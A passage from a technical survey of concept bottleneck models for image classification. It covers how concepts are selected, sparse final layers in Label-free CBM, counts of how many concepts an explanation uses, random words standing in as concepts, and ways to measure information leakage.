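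Choosing the phrases that best match the class worked worse than choosing at random, probably because the best matches resemble each other or fit many classes. The full rule beat random choice by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by only 0.65 points with all the data. With 50 phrases per class and plenty of examples, the head can learn a workable combination from almost any selection. Later experiments showed that even random words can perform as well as generated concepts.

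Selection matters more when the concept set is small. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by their average positive activation and compares the top-ranked ones with random subsets. On CUB, using the top-ranked concepts instead of random ones raised accuracy by 27.7 percentage points with 50 concepts in total and by 23.8 points with 100. With larger sets, random subsets did about as well or slightly better. Another approach, one of the five selection rules in *Concept Flow Models* (2026), is to fit a sparse linear classifier to all the candidates and keep the concepts it uses.

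### How people rated the concepts

For 20 classes in each dataset, Yang and colleagues took the five phrases with the highest weights in the trained head and asked crowdworkers which images each phrase described. Factuality is the share of images the phrase describes in a sample of about ten from the class. Groundability is the same share for the roughly ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase, so it tests whether the concept score measures what the phrase describes.

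| | LaBo | Random choice of phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |

On average across the datasets, the selection rule made the phrases slightly more factual but much less groundable. Workers thought a typical top phrase fitted only one or two of the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to it. Low image resolution explains part of this for the two CIFAR datasets, but groundability on CUB was also only 15.6%, compared with 23.1% for phrases chosen at random. The workers judged few phrases nonsensical (8.0%) or non-visual (4.8%), so most of the failures were phrases that could in principle describe an image.

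Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule favours specific, varied phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. The way they calculate discriminability may also contribute, because it uses CLIP's scores. A phrase does well whenever its scores are concentrated in one class, whether or not CLIP is responding to the property the phrase names. "Named after the city of barberton" could do well for that reason.

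### Choosing phrases that rebuild the image

Gong and colleagues get candidate concepts from the images, using units that a sparse autoencoder finds in CLIP's image features. A multimodal model describes the images that activate each unit most. A language model then turns the descriptions into phrases and rates them from 1 to 10, and only phrases rated above 6 stay in the pool.

Their selection rule approximates each image's CLIP vector by mixing the vectors of the chosen phrases. Gong and colleagues look for the set C that minimises the total squared error over a sample of training images,

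Σᵢ min ‖Iᵢ − Σ βᵢ꜀ t꜀‖²,

where Iᵢ is the vector of image i, t꜀ the vector of phrase c, and the coefficients βᵢ꜀ are the best possible for that image. At each step they add the phrase that reduces this error most. The rule never uses the class labels, so it favours phrases that account for a lot of variation among the images, even if they don't separate the classes.

This search treats near-duplicates differently from LaBo's. It excludes a phrase only if its vector is an exact combination of those already chosen. Imagine two phrases with a similarity of 0.95 and an image vector in the same plane, at right angles to the first phrase. The first phrase alone explains none of the image and the second alone about 10% of its squared length, but together they reproduce it exactly. The second phrase gains value once the first is in the set, which is the opposite of diminishing returns, so the 63%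 guarantee doesn't carry over. (Gong and colleagues don't claim that it does.)

The example also shows a problem for ranked lists. This model uses its coefficients as concept scores, and two phrases that mean nearly the same thing get scores of about −3.0 and 3.2. Their contributions to a class would be large and mostly cancel. In LaBo, a phrase's score depends only on the phrase and the image, but in this model it also depends on which other phrases are in the set.

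The model averaged 86.97% on the same 11 datasets, 1.25 points above LaBo and 0.41 below the linear probe. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy nearly levelled off at about 300 phrases in total, regardless of the number of classes. LaBo uses 500, 5,000 and 10,000 phrases by default for these datasets. The smaller set consists of general phrases that many classes share. In the published ImageNet examples, "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three concepts for both a cock and a Tibetan terrier.

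However, Gong and colleagues tuned the number of non-zero coefficients per image from 650 upwards for their models. The version of CLIP behind the 86.97% figure uses vectors of 768 numbers, so 650 independent phrases can rebuild almost any image vector, whatever the phrases mean. It is therefore unsurprising that the model nearly matches the probe. Its explanations list three of the 650 or more concepts that enter the sum.

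### Adding concepts until the set is complete

In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) choose concepts for classifying texts such as news stories and legal provisions. Their method, CT-CBM, converts an existing classifier into a bottleneck model. A small language model labels each text with topics, and clustering merges similar topics into candidate concepts.

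Each candidate's score is its importance multiplied by its identifiability, so a concept that matters but is hard to detect gets a low score. Bhan and colleagues measure importance by how much the existing classifier's output for the correct class depends on the concept's direction in that classifier's internal features, ignoring the sign and averaging over the training texts. Identifiability is how accurately a simple threshold along that direction detects the concept.

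The scores ignore overlap between concepts, so Bhan and colleagues group concepts that tend to occur in the same texts. They then take the best concept from each group in turn until at least 99% of the training texts contain a chosen concept. Without this grouping, the final set for AG News, a collection of news stories, had 19 concepts instead of 12.

They then train two versions of the model. One predicts from the concepts alone, and the other also has a branch that passes information from the backbone straight to the prediction. If the first performs at least 95% as well as the second, they call the set of concepts complete and discard the branch. Otherwise they add another concept from each group and train again.

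The resulting sets had 12 to 19 concepts, versus 41 to 78 for two rival methods, and accuracy was usually within a percentage point of the original classifier's. On medical abstracts, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 56.7% with one of the classifiers, although the rival methods lost about as much. "Complete" therefore means that the extra branch adds little, but the model may still lose information that the original classifier used.

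Of these selection orders, this one is closest to a ranking by importance. But it reflects how important the concepts were to the old classifier, averaged over many texts, and the new head learns its own weights. With only a dozen or so concepts, though, a reader can look at all the contributions and doesn't need a shortened list.

### When selection order becomes the order of use

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the selection order part of the prediction. It first trains an ordinary network, the teacher, on the same backbone. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs with the concepts chosen so far, then adds the candidate that best matches the remaining error. It considers only candidates that are active in parts of the input that influence the teacher's output but not yet the bottleneck model's. A near-duplicate scores poorly because the existing concepts have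 already removed most of the error it could explain. Across six image datasets, this method selected 145 concepts on average, compared with 231 for random choice, and the smaller sets were also more accurate.

To train the final head, Stammer and colleagues repeatedly set every concept after a random point in the ordered list to zero, so that the head learns to predict from the first two concepts, the first ten or all of them. For a new image, the head adds concepts in the order they were selected and stops when its confidence passes a threshold. It reached 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla with two active concepts, and 95% on one of a polar bear with 14.

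The order now determines which concepts can affect a prediction, since those after the stopping point have no influence. The first concept selected may still contribute less than the last one selected.

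## Sparse final layers and the length of an explanation: Label-free CBM

LaBo gives every phrase a positive weight for every class, so each bird species' score is a sum of 10,000 terms. A smaller concept set would shorten the sum but might leave out concepts that some classes need. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) keeps a large set and trains the final layer so that each class uses only about 30 concepts from it. The resulting model, Label-free CBM, needs no concept labels and works with any backbone.

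### From 177 candidate concepts to 142

Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for three things about each class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. The second prompt adds surroundings, such as "a gas station", so a ranked list can include things that aren't part of the object. For CUB, they used only the prompt about features.

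Five filters then shrink the pool. On CIFAR-10 they worked as follows:

| Filter | What it deletes | Examples | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 177 |
| Length | Names over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | Names too similar to a class | "a cat", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Names too similar to another concept | "4 wheels", given "four wheels" | 154 |
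| Presence | Concepts that CLIP doesn't find in the training images | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Fit | Concepts that the trained layer scores poorly | "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The presence filter deleted the concept "legs" even though the dataset contains many dogs and horses. The filter evidently depends on what CLIP can recognise in very small pictures.

The filters hardly affect accuracy, which was 86.26% with all of them and 86.56% with none, but they do change the explanations. Without filters, the explanation for the class "automobile" was circular, since the three largest weights belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". With them, the largest belonged to "four wheels" and "a steering wheel".

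### Fitting the concept scores to CLIP

Each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. To find the weights, Oikarinen and colleagues compare the scores with CLIP's similarities over the whole training set. For one concept, let pᵢ be CLIP's similarity for image i and qᵢ the model's own score, both standardised. Training maximises

sim(p, q) = Σ pᵢ³qᵢ³ / (√Σpᵢ⁶ · √Σqᵢ⁶).

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists after cubing every entry. Cubing gives more influence to images in which the concept stands out. An image with p = q = 3 adds 729 to the numerator, and one with p = q = 1 adds 1. Without cubing, they would add 9 and 1. After training, the fit filter drops any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on validation images.

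CLIP is no longer needed once the layer is trained, so the backbone can be a specialist network, such as one trained on birds.

Crowdworkers checked the 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model by viewing the ten highest-scoring images for each. They agreed that the concept's name matched the images in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for units of the original backbone, which had automatically generated descriptions. But the highest-scoring images provide little evidence about whether average or low scores are accurate, and the explanations also use low scores.

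### The elastic-net penalty

The head is linear. Oikarinen and colleagues train it by minimising

Σᵢ L(W s(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ R(W),

where s(xᵢ) holds the standardised concept scores of image i, W the weights and b the constants. L is the usual classification loss, which is large when the correct class yᵢ gets a low probability. R is the elastic-net penalty, in its usual form

R(W) = (1 − α)/2 · Σ w² + α · Σ |w|,

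summed over all weights w. The sum of squares is the L2 part and the sum of absolute values the L1 part.

The L1 and L2 parts of the penalty affect small weights differently. Reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the L1 penalty as much as reducing it from 1.02 to 1.01, so a weight that barely improves the fit goes to zero. The same reduction lowers the L2 penalty less when the weight is smaller, so L2 alone shrinks weights without removing them. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost pure L1, and chose λ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. In the ImageNet model, 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights are non-zero.

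### Two concepts with identical scores

A concept with zero weight can still be relevant. Suppose two concepts have the same score s for every image. The weights (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) all add 0.8s to the class score, so all three heads make the same predictions, and the data can't determine which one ranks the concepts correctly. If s = 1 and a third concept contributes 0.5, the weights (0.8, 0) put the first concept at the top of the list and leave the second off it, while (0.4, 0.4) put the third concept at the top and the other two tied below it.

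The penalty can settle it, for reasons unrelated to the images:

| Weights | L1: sum of absolute values | L2: sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split. The L1 penalty is the same for all three splits, though it rules out combinations with needlessly large weights, such as (5, −4.2), that give the same predictions. Two concepts rarely have exactly the same scores, and when they differ, L1 tends to put all the weight on whichever fits slightly better. When the scores are identical and α is 0.99, the full penalty is 0.7936 for the equal split and 0.7952 for the other two. This difference is so small that a tiny advantage in fit can outweigh it.

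Label-free CBM's duplicate filter removes only some redundant concepts, because it compares the concepts' names. "A steering wheel" and "a dashboard" are different enough to pass, but a photograph that shows one often shows the other.

Oikarinen and colleagues saw something similar when they generated a new concept set for ImageNet. The retrained model had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and its accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original set. Its explanations of the same images used partly different concepts, and shared concepts, such as "toiletries", made different contributions. Each explanation correctly describes how its own model calculates its prediction, but a reader who wants to know which properties of the image matter would get a different answer from each model.

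### What standardising does to a contribution

In symbols, standardising turns a score s into (s − μ)/σ, where μ is the concept's training average and σ its standard deviation. Any linear head can be rewritten to use the new scores:

w·s = wσ · (s − μ)/σ + wμ.

The new weight is wσ, and wμ is added to the class's constant. Predictions stay the same, but the contribution changes from ws to w(s − μ), which measures how far the concept moves the class score from its value for an average image.

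This can reverse a ranking. Take two concepts with raw CLIP similarities as scores:

| Concept | Average | Standard deviation | Score | Weight | Contribution | Standardised score | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 30 | 8.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hooked bill | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 20 | 4.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

"Yellow belly" ranks first before standardising, mostly because CLIP gives it a fairly high similarity for every bird. After standardising, "hooked bill" ranks first because this bird's bill is much more hooked than average. The standardised ranking is usually more informative about the photograph, but it depends on the other images in the training set, and if those were all canaries, a yellow belly would contribute almost nothing.

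Standardising also makes the penalty fairer, because otherwise a concept whose scores vary little would need a larger weight to have the same effect, and so would incur a larger penalty.

Setting a concept's score to zero also sets it to the level of an average image. Label-free CBM misclassified a strainer in one ImageNet picture as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. Oikarinen and colleagues changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, in effect treating the picture as about as hat-like as an average ImageNet picture. The prediction then changed to strainer.

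### The bar for all the other concepts

Label-free CBM displays a prediction as a bar chart. Each bar is a concept's contribution to the predicted class, with the largest absolute values at the top, and one more bar adds up everything else. A concept with a below-average score appears as "NOT" followed by its name. For a correctly identified red-headed woodpecker, the longest bar was "a red head", while "NOT a rosy breast" also raised the score. (In the diagrams that show a whole class, "NOT" marks a negative weight instead.)

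Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found in *VLG-CBM* that "NOT" entries made up 23% of Label-free CBM's top five concepts for CUB photographs. They also printed the concept contributions for individual birds. This table shows one photograph under the original model (left) and under a sparser version with an average of five weights per class (right).

| Original head | Contribution | Sparser head | Contribution |
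|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow head | 1.96 | A yellow head | 2.36 |
| NOT a red crest on the head | 0.99 | Yellow or orange plumage | 0.60 |
| Orange legs | 0.99 | Orange legs | 0.17 |
| Yellow or orange plumage | 0.80 | A black ring around the bill | 0.08 |
| A bright orange breast | 0.76 | Glossy black wings | 0.00 |
| Sum of other concepts | 5.53 | Sum of other concepts | 0.00 |

In the original model, the five named concepts add up to 5.50, slightly less than the bar for all the others, so about half of the class score (leaving aside the constant) comes from unnamed concepts. The sparser model's list is complete to two decimal places, but it explains a different model. The absence of a red crest, joint second on the left, is not in the list on the right.

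Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the top five concepts often account for 60–70% of a decision in their sparse ImageNet model, but only a few per cent in a dense model, whose final layer is trained without the sparsity penalty. For one picture of a poodle, the dense model's chart combined 4,512 other features into its final entry. Crowdworkers who compared the two models' explanations found them about equally reasonable. But they saw only the names of the top five concepts, which were often similar for both models, so they could not tell how much each list left out.

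Even a short final bar can be misleading, because it sums positive and negative contributions. If the remaining concepts contribute +4 and −4, the bar has no length, yet removing half of those concepts could change the prediction. Cancellation is a particular problem for dense heads. For the bird in the table, two top concepts in LM4CV, a dense model, added 242 to the class score, while the concepts outside its top five subtracted 257 overall.

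To test whether five concepts are enough, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each CUB species and set the rest to zero. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12% of predictions in their own model, VLG-CBM, as expected, since that model was trained to have about five weights per class. The test removes weights from all 200 species at once, so it doesn't isolate the explanation of any one prediction. It also keeps the largest weights rather than the largest contributions, which may be different concepts. Still, a reader who used only the five main concepts per species to reproduce the original Label-free CBM's decisions would get about half of them wrong.

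### Counting weights or counting contributions

Srivastava and colleagues proposed a standard measure of sparsity, the number of effective concepts (NEC). For C classes and K concepts,

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵣ Σₖ 1[wₖᵣ ≠ 0],

where wₖᵣ is the weight of concept k for class r, and the bracket counts 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. They wanted explanations short enough to check, fair comparisons between models, and a limit on leakage, since a head with many weights can be accurate even when its concepts mean nothing.

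To reach a given NEC, they start with a λ large enough to leave very few weights, lower it step by step, and pick the head whose NEC is closest to the target. They then delete the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target exactly. Label-free CBM's accuracy, shown here in per cent, depends heavily on the target. The first two rows are Oikarinen and colleagues' results, and the last is from Srivastava and colleagues.

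| Non-zero weights per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 74.09 |
| 25 to 35 | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 71.95 |
| 5 on average | 84.05 | 56.52 | 53.51 | 60.30 |

Cutting a dense head to about 30 weights reduces accuracy only slightly, and not at all on CUB, because the dense head overfits there. Cutting further, from 30 to five, lowers it by about 21 points on CUB. Researchers haven't settled on one target. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), for example, compares its main results at an NEC of about 30.

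NEC depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, suggest counting contributions instead. Let uₖ be the absolute value of concept k's contribution to a class for one image, and sort these from largest to smallest as u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on. For a chosen share τ, such as 95%, find the smallest number m for which

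u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₘ₎ ≥ τ · (u₁ + … + u_K).

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of m over all images and classes:

NCC = (1/(N·C)) · Σᵢ Σᵣ mᵢᵣ,

where N is the number of images. It can also be averaged over predicted classes only. Because it uses absolute values, positive and negative contributions can't cancel.

In the earlier example with four concepts, the contributions to species A were 1.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 2.9. The top two make up 83% of the total and the top three 97%, so m is 3. For species B, the absolute contributions were 1.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The top two make up 95.2%, which is just enough, so m is 2. This image's NCC is therefore 2.5. The NEC is 3.5, because A has four non-zero weights and B has three.

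The three concepts that cover 95% of A's total include "yellow belly", which adds nothing to A's lead over B. They leave out "wing bars", so they cover only 92% of that lead. NCC measures how much of a class score the list covers, which may differ from how much of the decision it covers.

### When the two counts disagree

NCC can't be higher than NEC, because a concept with zero weight contributes nothing. It can be much lower if a class needs many concepts but only a few matter in any one picture. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in fields. The class may need separate concepts for cut yellow flesh, spiky leaves and rows of plants, but a single photograph rarely shows them all.

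A low NEC restricts the concept vocabulary most when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 15 non-zero weights in total, so the model can use at most 15 concepts. With 1,000 classes it allows 5,000 weights, which hardly restricts the vocabulary.

De Santis and colleagues' method found 73 concepts for a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, but an NEC of 5 would leave at most 35 of them in use. For ImageNet, it found 2,648 concepts, just over half the number of weights that an NEC of 5 allows, so all of them could be used.

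NCC allows a larger vocabulary but leaves some contributions off the list. At 95% coverage, the list can omit up to 5% of the absolute contributions, which could be enough to decide between two classes with nearly equal scores. At 100% coverage, it omits nothing, and NCC equals NEC unless some concept scores are exactly zero.

### Selecting concepts separately for each image

Both counts cover one class at a time. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) instead counted all the concepts used for an image, meaning those with a non-zero score and a non-zero weight for at least one class. By this count, Label-free CBM uses an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts per ImageNet image.

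This is compatible with an NEC of about 35, because each class uses a different set of about 35 concepts and the 1,000 classes together use nearly all of them. Concept scores are also almost never exactly zero, so even a concept that is absent from the picture affects some class. Explaining the model's score for "strainer" would take about 35 terms, while explaining why "strainer" beat all 999 other classes would take thousands.

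Schrodi and colleagues' own model, UCBM, reduces this number by choosing concepts separately for each image. It takes its concepts from patterns in the backbone's activations and measures how closely each image's activations align with each pattern. A gate then subtracts a learned threshold oⱼ from each score and sets negative results to zero:

gated score of concept j = max(0, sⱼ − oⱼ).

An elastic-net penalty on the gated scores keeps most of them at zero, and another on the head's weights limits how many concepts each class uses. Schrodi and colleagues found that the head tended to rely too much on a single concept, so they also switched off concepts at random during training.

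On ImageNet, UCBM used 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image on average and reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for Label-free CBM on the same backbone. On CUB, it used a larger share of its concepts, about 81 of 200. UCBM's concepts have no names, so readers have to work out what the typical image patches shown for each one have in common.

A later version, in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts instead. With 42 concepts per ImageNet image, accuracy was 79.3%. The selection made less difference to the explanation of the predicted class alone. On average, about five concepts covered 95% of that class's absolute contributions with the selection, compared with about nine without it.

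One mistake by the 2024 model shows that a short list of concepts can still be misleading. The model classified an electric ray as a stingray, scoring 1.97 for "stingray" and 1.65 for "electric ray". The largest contribution to "stingray" was 1.77, from a concept that Schrodi and colleagues labelled "blue/green dots". But the concept that separated the two classes most was "dotted ray skin", which added 0.62 to "electric ray" and took 0.93 from "stingray". A very similar concept, "blue dotted ray skin", favoured "stingray" by 0.78, although a reader who saw only the names would probably expect both concepts to favour the same class.

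Selecting concepts for each image also brings back a form of interaction between them. Once the model has selected its 42 concepts, their contributions add up as in any linear head. But if someone corrects a concept's score upwards and it enters the top 42, another concept drops out, along with its contribution. The list gives the full sum for this image, but readers can't use it alone to predict the effect of such a correction, which also depends on the scores of unlisted concepts.

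## Random words as concepts: high accuracy without meaning

A short list of concepts can account for nearly all of a class score and still mislead, because the concepts' names may not describe what their scores measure. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the names matter for accuracy by replacing them with random words.

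One experiment used CLIP to score phrases against each bird photograph in the CUB dataset, then trained a linear head on the scores. For some models, the phrases were GPT-3's answers when asked which visual features distinguish each species. Others used strings of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random words classified the birds as well as GPT-3's descriptions did. With 256, the random words were only slightly less accurate, but with 64 they were far less accurate than GPT-3's descriptions.

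Yan and colleagues also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". Although these phrases refer to birds, they did better than random words only when there were few phrases, and worse when there were many. Yan and colleagues conjecture that the text vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular to each other. The version of CLIP they used describes an image with 512 numbers, and measuring the image in 512 perpendicular directions preserves all of that information. Phrases about coloured wings have similar vectors, so adding more of them mostly repeats the same measurements.

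This would also explain why LaBo's selection rule made so little difference when there were plenty of training images, since almost any 10,000 phrases preserve all the information CLIP extracts from the photograph.

### How a head rebuilds the backbone's features

Suppose a backbone produces two features, a₁ and a₂, and an ordinary classifier computes the score for "cardinal" as 3a₁ + a₂. We insert two arbitrary concepts:

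- "pizza" = a₁ + a₂
- "violin" = a₁ − a₂

A head with weights 2 and 1 then gives 2(a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ + a₂, as before. For a photograph with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, "pizza" contributes 6 and "violin" contributes 1, which add up to the correct total of 7. The model's output matches the original classifier's on every photograph.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Let d be the number of features, k the number of concepts and w the weights of any linear classifier on the features. If the concept layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, the best linear head on top of it reproduces the classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

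λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The head can only combine the k random directions it receives. On average, these capture a share k/d of the squared length of w, and the bound comes from the part they miss. With 512 features, 256 random concepts miss half of the squared length and 64 miss 87.5%. The formula limits the error in a class score, and a class score can be somewhat wrong without changing which class wins, so 256 random phrases can still classify well.

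Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that even fewer random concepts can be enough. They write down a head that recovers the original prediction exactly, under three assumptions:

- The features vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz, where z has m entries and the columns of U are those directions.
- The original classifier is linear up to the softmax, with weights W.
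- The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that the head can undo, such as tanh.

The head first undoes σ, which leaves PUz. The matrix PU has at least as many rows as columns, and because P is random, its columns are independent with probability 1. The head can therefore solve for z, multiply by U to get the features back, and apply the original weights:

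h(c) = softmax(W · U(PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)),

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that does the solving. If σ changes nothing, all of this collapses into one linear layer.

The number of concepts needed is now m instead of d, and m may be much smaller. Real features probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random projections needed to preserve distances grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the features would then require a more flexible head, and they acknowledge that the features may not lie near a low-dimensional surface.

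The experiments support this argument. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a model with random projections approached the accuracy of a model without a bottleneck as the number of projections grew. Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and models with concepts from a separate annotated dataset were only marginally more accurate than random projections of the same size, so high accuracy is not evidence that a large set of concepts is meaningful.

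### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage occurs when the head uses information beyond what the concepts' names mean. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can make the tumour grade score also encode signs of spread. A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites this information, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

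Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage occurs when a concept's score contains more information about the class than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage occurs when the scores of two concepts contain more information about each other than the true concepts do.

Suppose two concepts are independent, each is present in half of the images, and the class is 1 whenever at least one of them is present. A model produces these scores:

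| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Class | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Present | Absent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Present | Present | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model gets every concept right. But the first score alone is enough to identify the class, since 0.1 always means class 0 and anything higher means class 1. If concept 1 is absent, the first score also shows whether concept 2 is present.

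To measure this, let H be entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, and let I be mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. With c for a true concept, ĉ for its score and y for the class, the concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)),

and the interconcept leakage between concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

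In the example, the true concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the class and its score removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62. The true concepts share no information, but their scores do, and ICL is 0.67.

Models with equally good concept and class predictions can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D objects, one with ten times the weight on concept errors. Both predicted all concepts and classes correctly. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model with the larger weight matched a head trained on true concepts. The other scored 67 percentage points lower because its head had learned to use information that the true values don't contain.

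Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On CUB, it was 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for an older measure. The older measure is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the score of another. It also gave nonzero leakage for models that pass only yes-or-no values to an independently trained head, which by design should have none.

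Correcting concepts is a less reliable test for concept embedding models, which give the head a vector for each concept. These vectors carry extra information about the class by design. On CUB, researchers have removed up to 90% of the concepts from such models with almost no loss of accuracy. Yet models with severe leakage can respond very well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues attribute this partly to training with simulated corrections, which can teach a model to put more information about the class into the vector it uses when the concept's value is correct.

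CTL and ICL are also limited because they compare the scores with the concept labels. A model that recognises a CUB species and fills in its usual attributes reproduces the majority-vote labels perfectly, so both measures are zero and would not detect the problem with the white-bellied black terns.

### Training on shuffled labels

Park tested leakage in November 2026 by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a train might get the labels of an apple. The labels keep the same frequencies and combinations but no longer describe their pictures. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

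The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for models trained on the true labels, after Park corrected 50 of the 892 concepts in random order.

| Model | True labels | Shuffled labels | True labels, 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 64.8 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 62.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 |
| Park's model with linked concepts | 65.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 |

Label-free CBM did as well with shuffled labels as with true ones. It passes 892 continuous scores to the head, and these evidently preserve enough of the backbone's features regardless of the training labels. In the other two models, the head receives only yes-or-no values. When the labels are shuffled, the concept layer learns little more than how common each concept is, so the head has almost no information for telling pictures apart.

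Park had to switch off Label-free CBM's fit filter for this test, because the filter would have removed every concept trained on shuffled labels. The result therefore shows that an ordinary Label-free CBM would have the same accuracy if its concepts were meaningless, not that they are meaningless.

The last column is more direct evidence about the ordinary model, which became less accurate as Park corrected its concepts. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections. Some of this loss may come from the correction method, which replaces a precise score with the average score of all training images with the same label. But a head that used only the presence or absence of each concept should have lost little accuracy from this replacement.

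### When one meaningless concept is enough

In all of these cases, meaningless concepts work because there are many of them, which is why Srivastava and colleagues wanted to limit the number of weights per class. However, De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM with random words as concepts could nearly match the accuracy of an ordinary network on CUB, even when an average of only about 1.5 concepts accounted for 95% of each class score.

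The cause is how VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model first proposes concepts for each class. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image, then searches each image only for the concepts proposed for its class. For example, it searches a photograph of a cardinal only for cardinal concepts. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence. Every other concept counts as absent, including those the detector never searched for. The concept layer learns from these labels and is followed by a sparse linear head.

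De Santis and colleagues replaced each concept with a random word after "bird", as in "bird pizza", and kept the assignment of concepts to species. Suppose "bird pizza" is assigned only to the cardinal, and the detector marks it as present in 60% of cardinal photographs, more or less at random. No other bird has the label, so the concept layer has to recognise cardinals to predict it. The "bird pizza" score then works as a cardinal detector, and the head needs only one weight on it to identify the species.

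Limiting the number of concepts does not prevent this problem. The limit helps with random projections because each carries only a little information about the class, but here a single score carries nearly all of it. The same problem occurs with real concept names. If training treats only photographs of cardinals as examples of "a red crest", and other red-crested birds as examples without one, the score can end up indicating cardinals rather than red crests.

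When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random words. Accuracy was 69.1% with real concepts and five contributing concepts per class, compared with 76.7% for the original network. Real concepts did slightly better than random words when few concepts contributed. The model also predicted concepts poorly, even when judged against the detector's own labels. Given one test photograph with a concept and one without it, the model scored the one with the concept higher only 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelling ImageNet this way would take an estimated 300 days on one graphics processor.

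The experiment also included De Santis and colleagues' own model, whose concepts come from the backbone. It was more accurate than random words when three to five concepts contributed, but only about as accurate with ten or more.

### Two ways a concept score can go wrong

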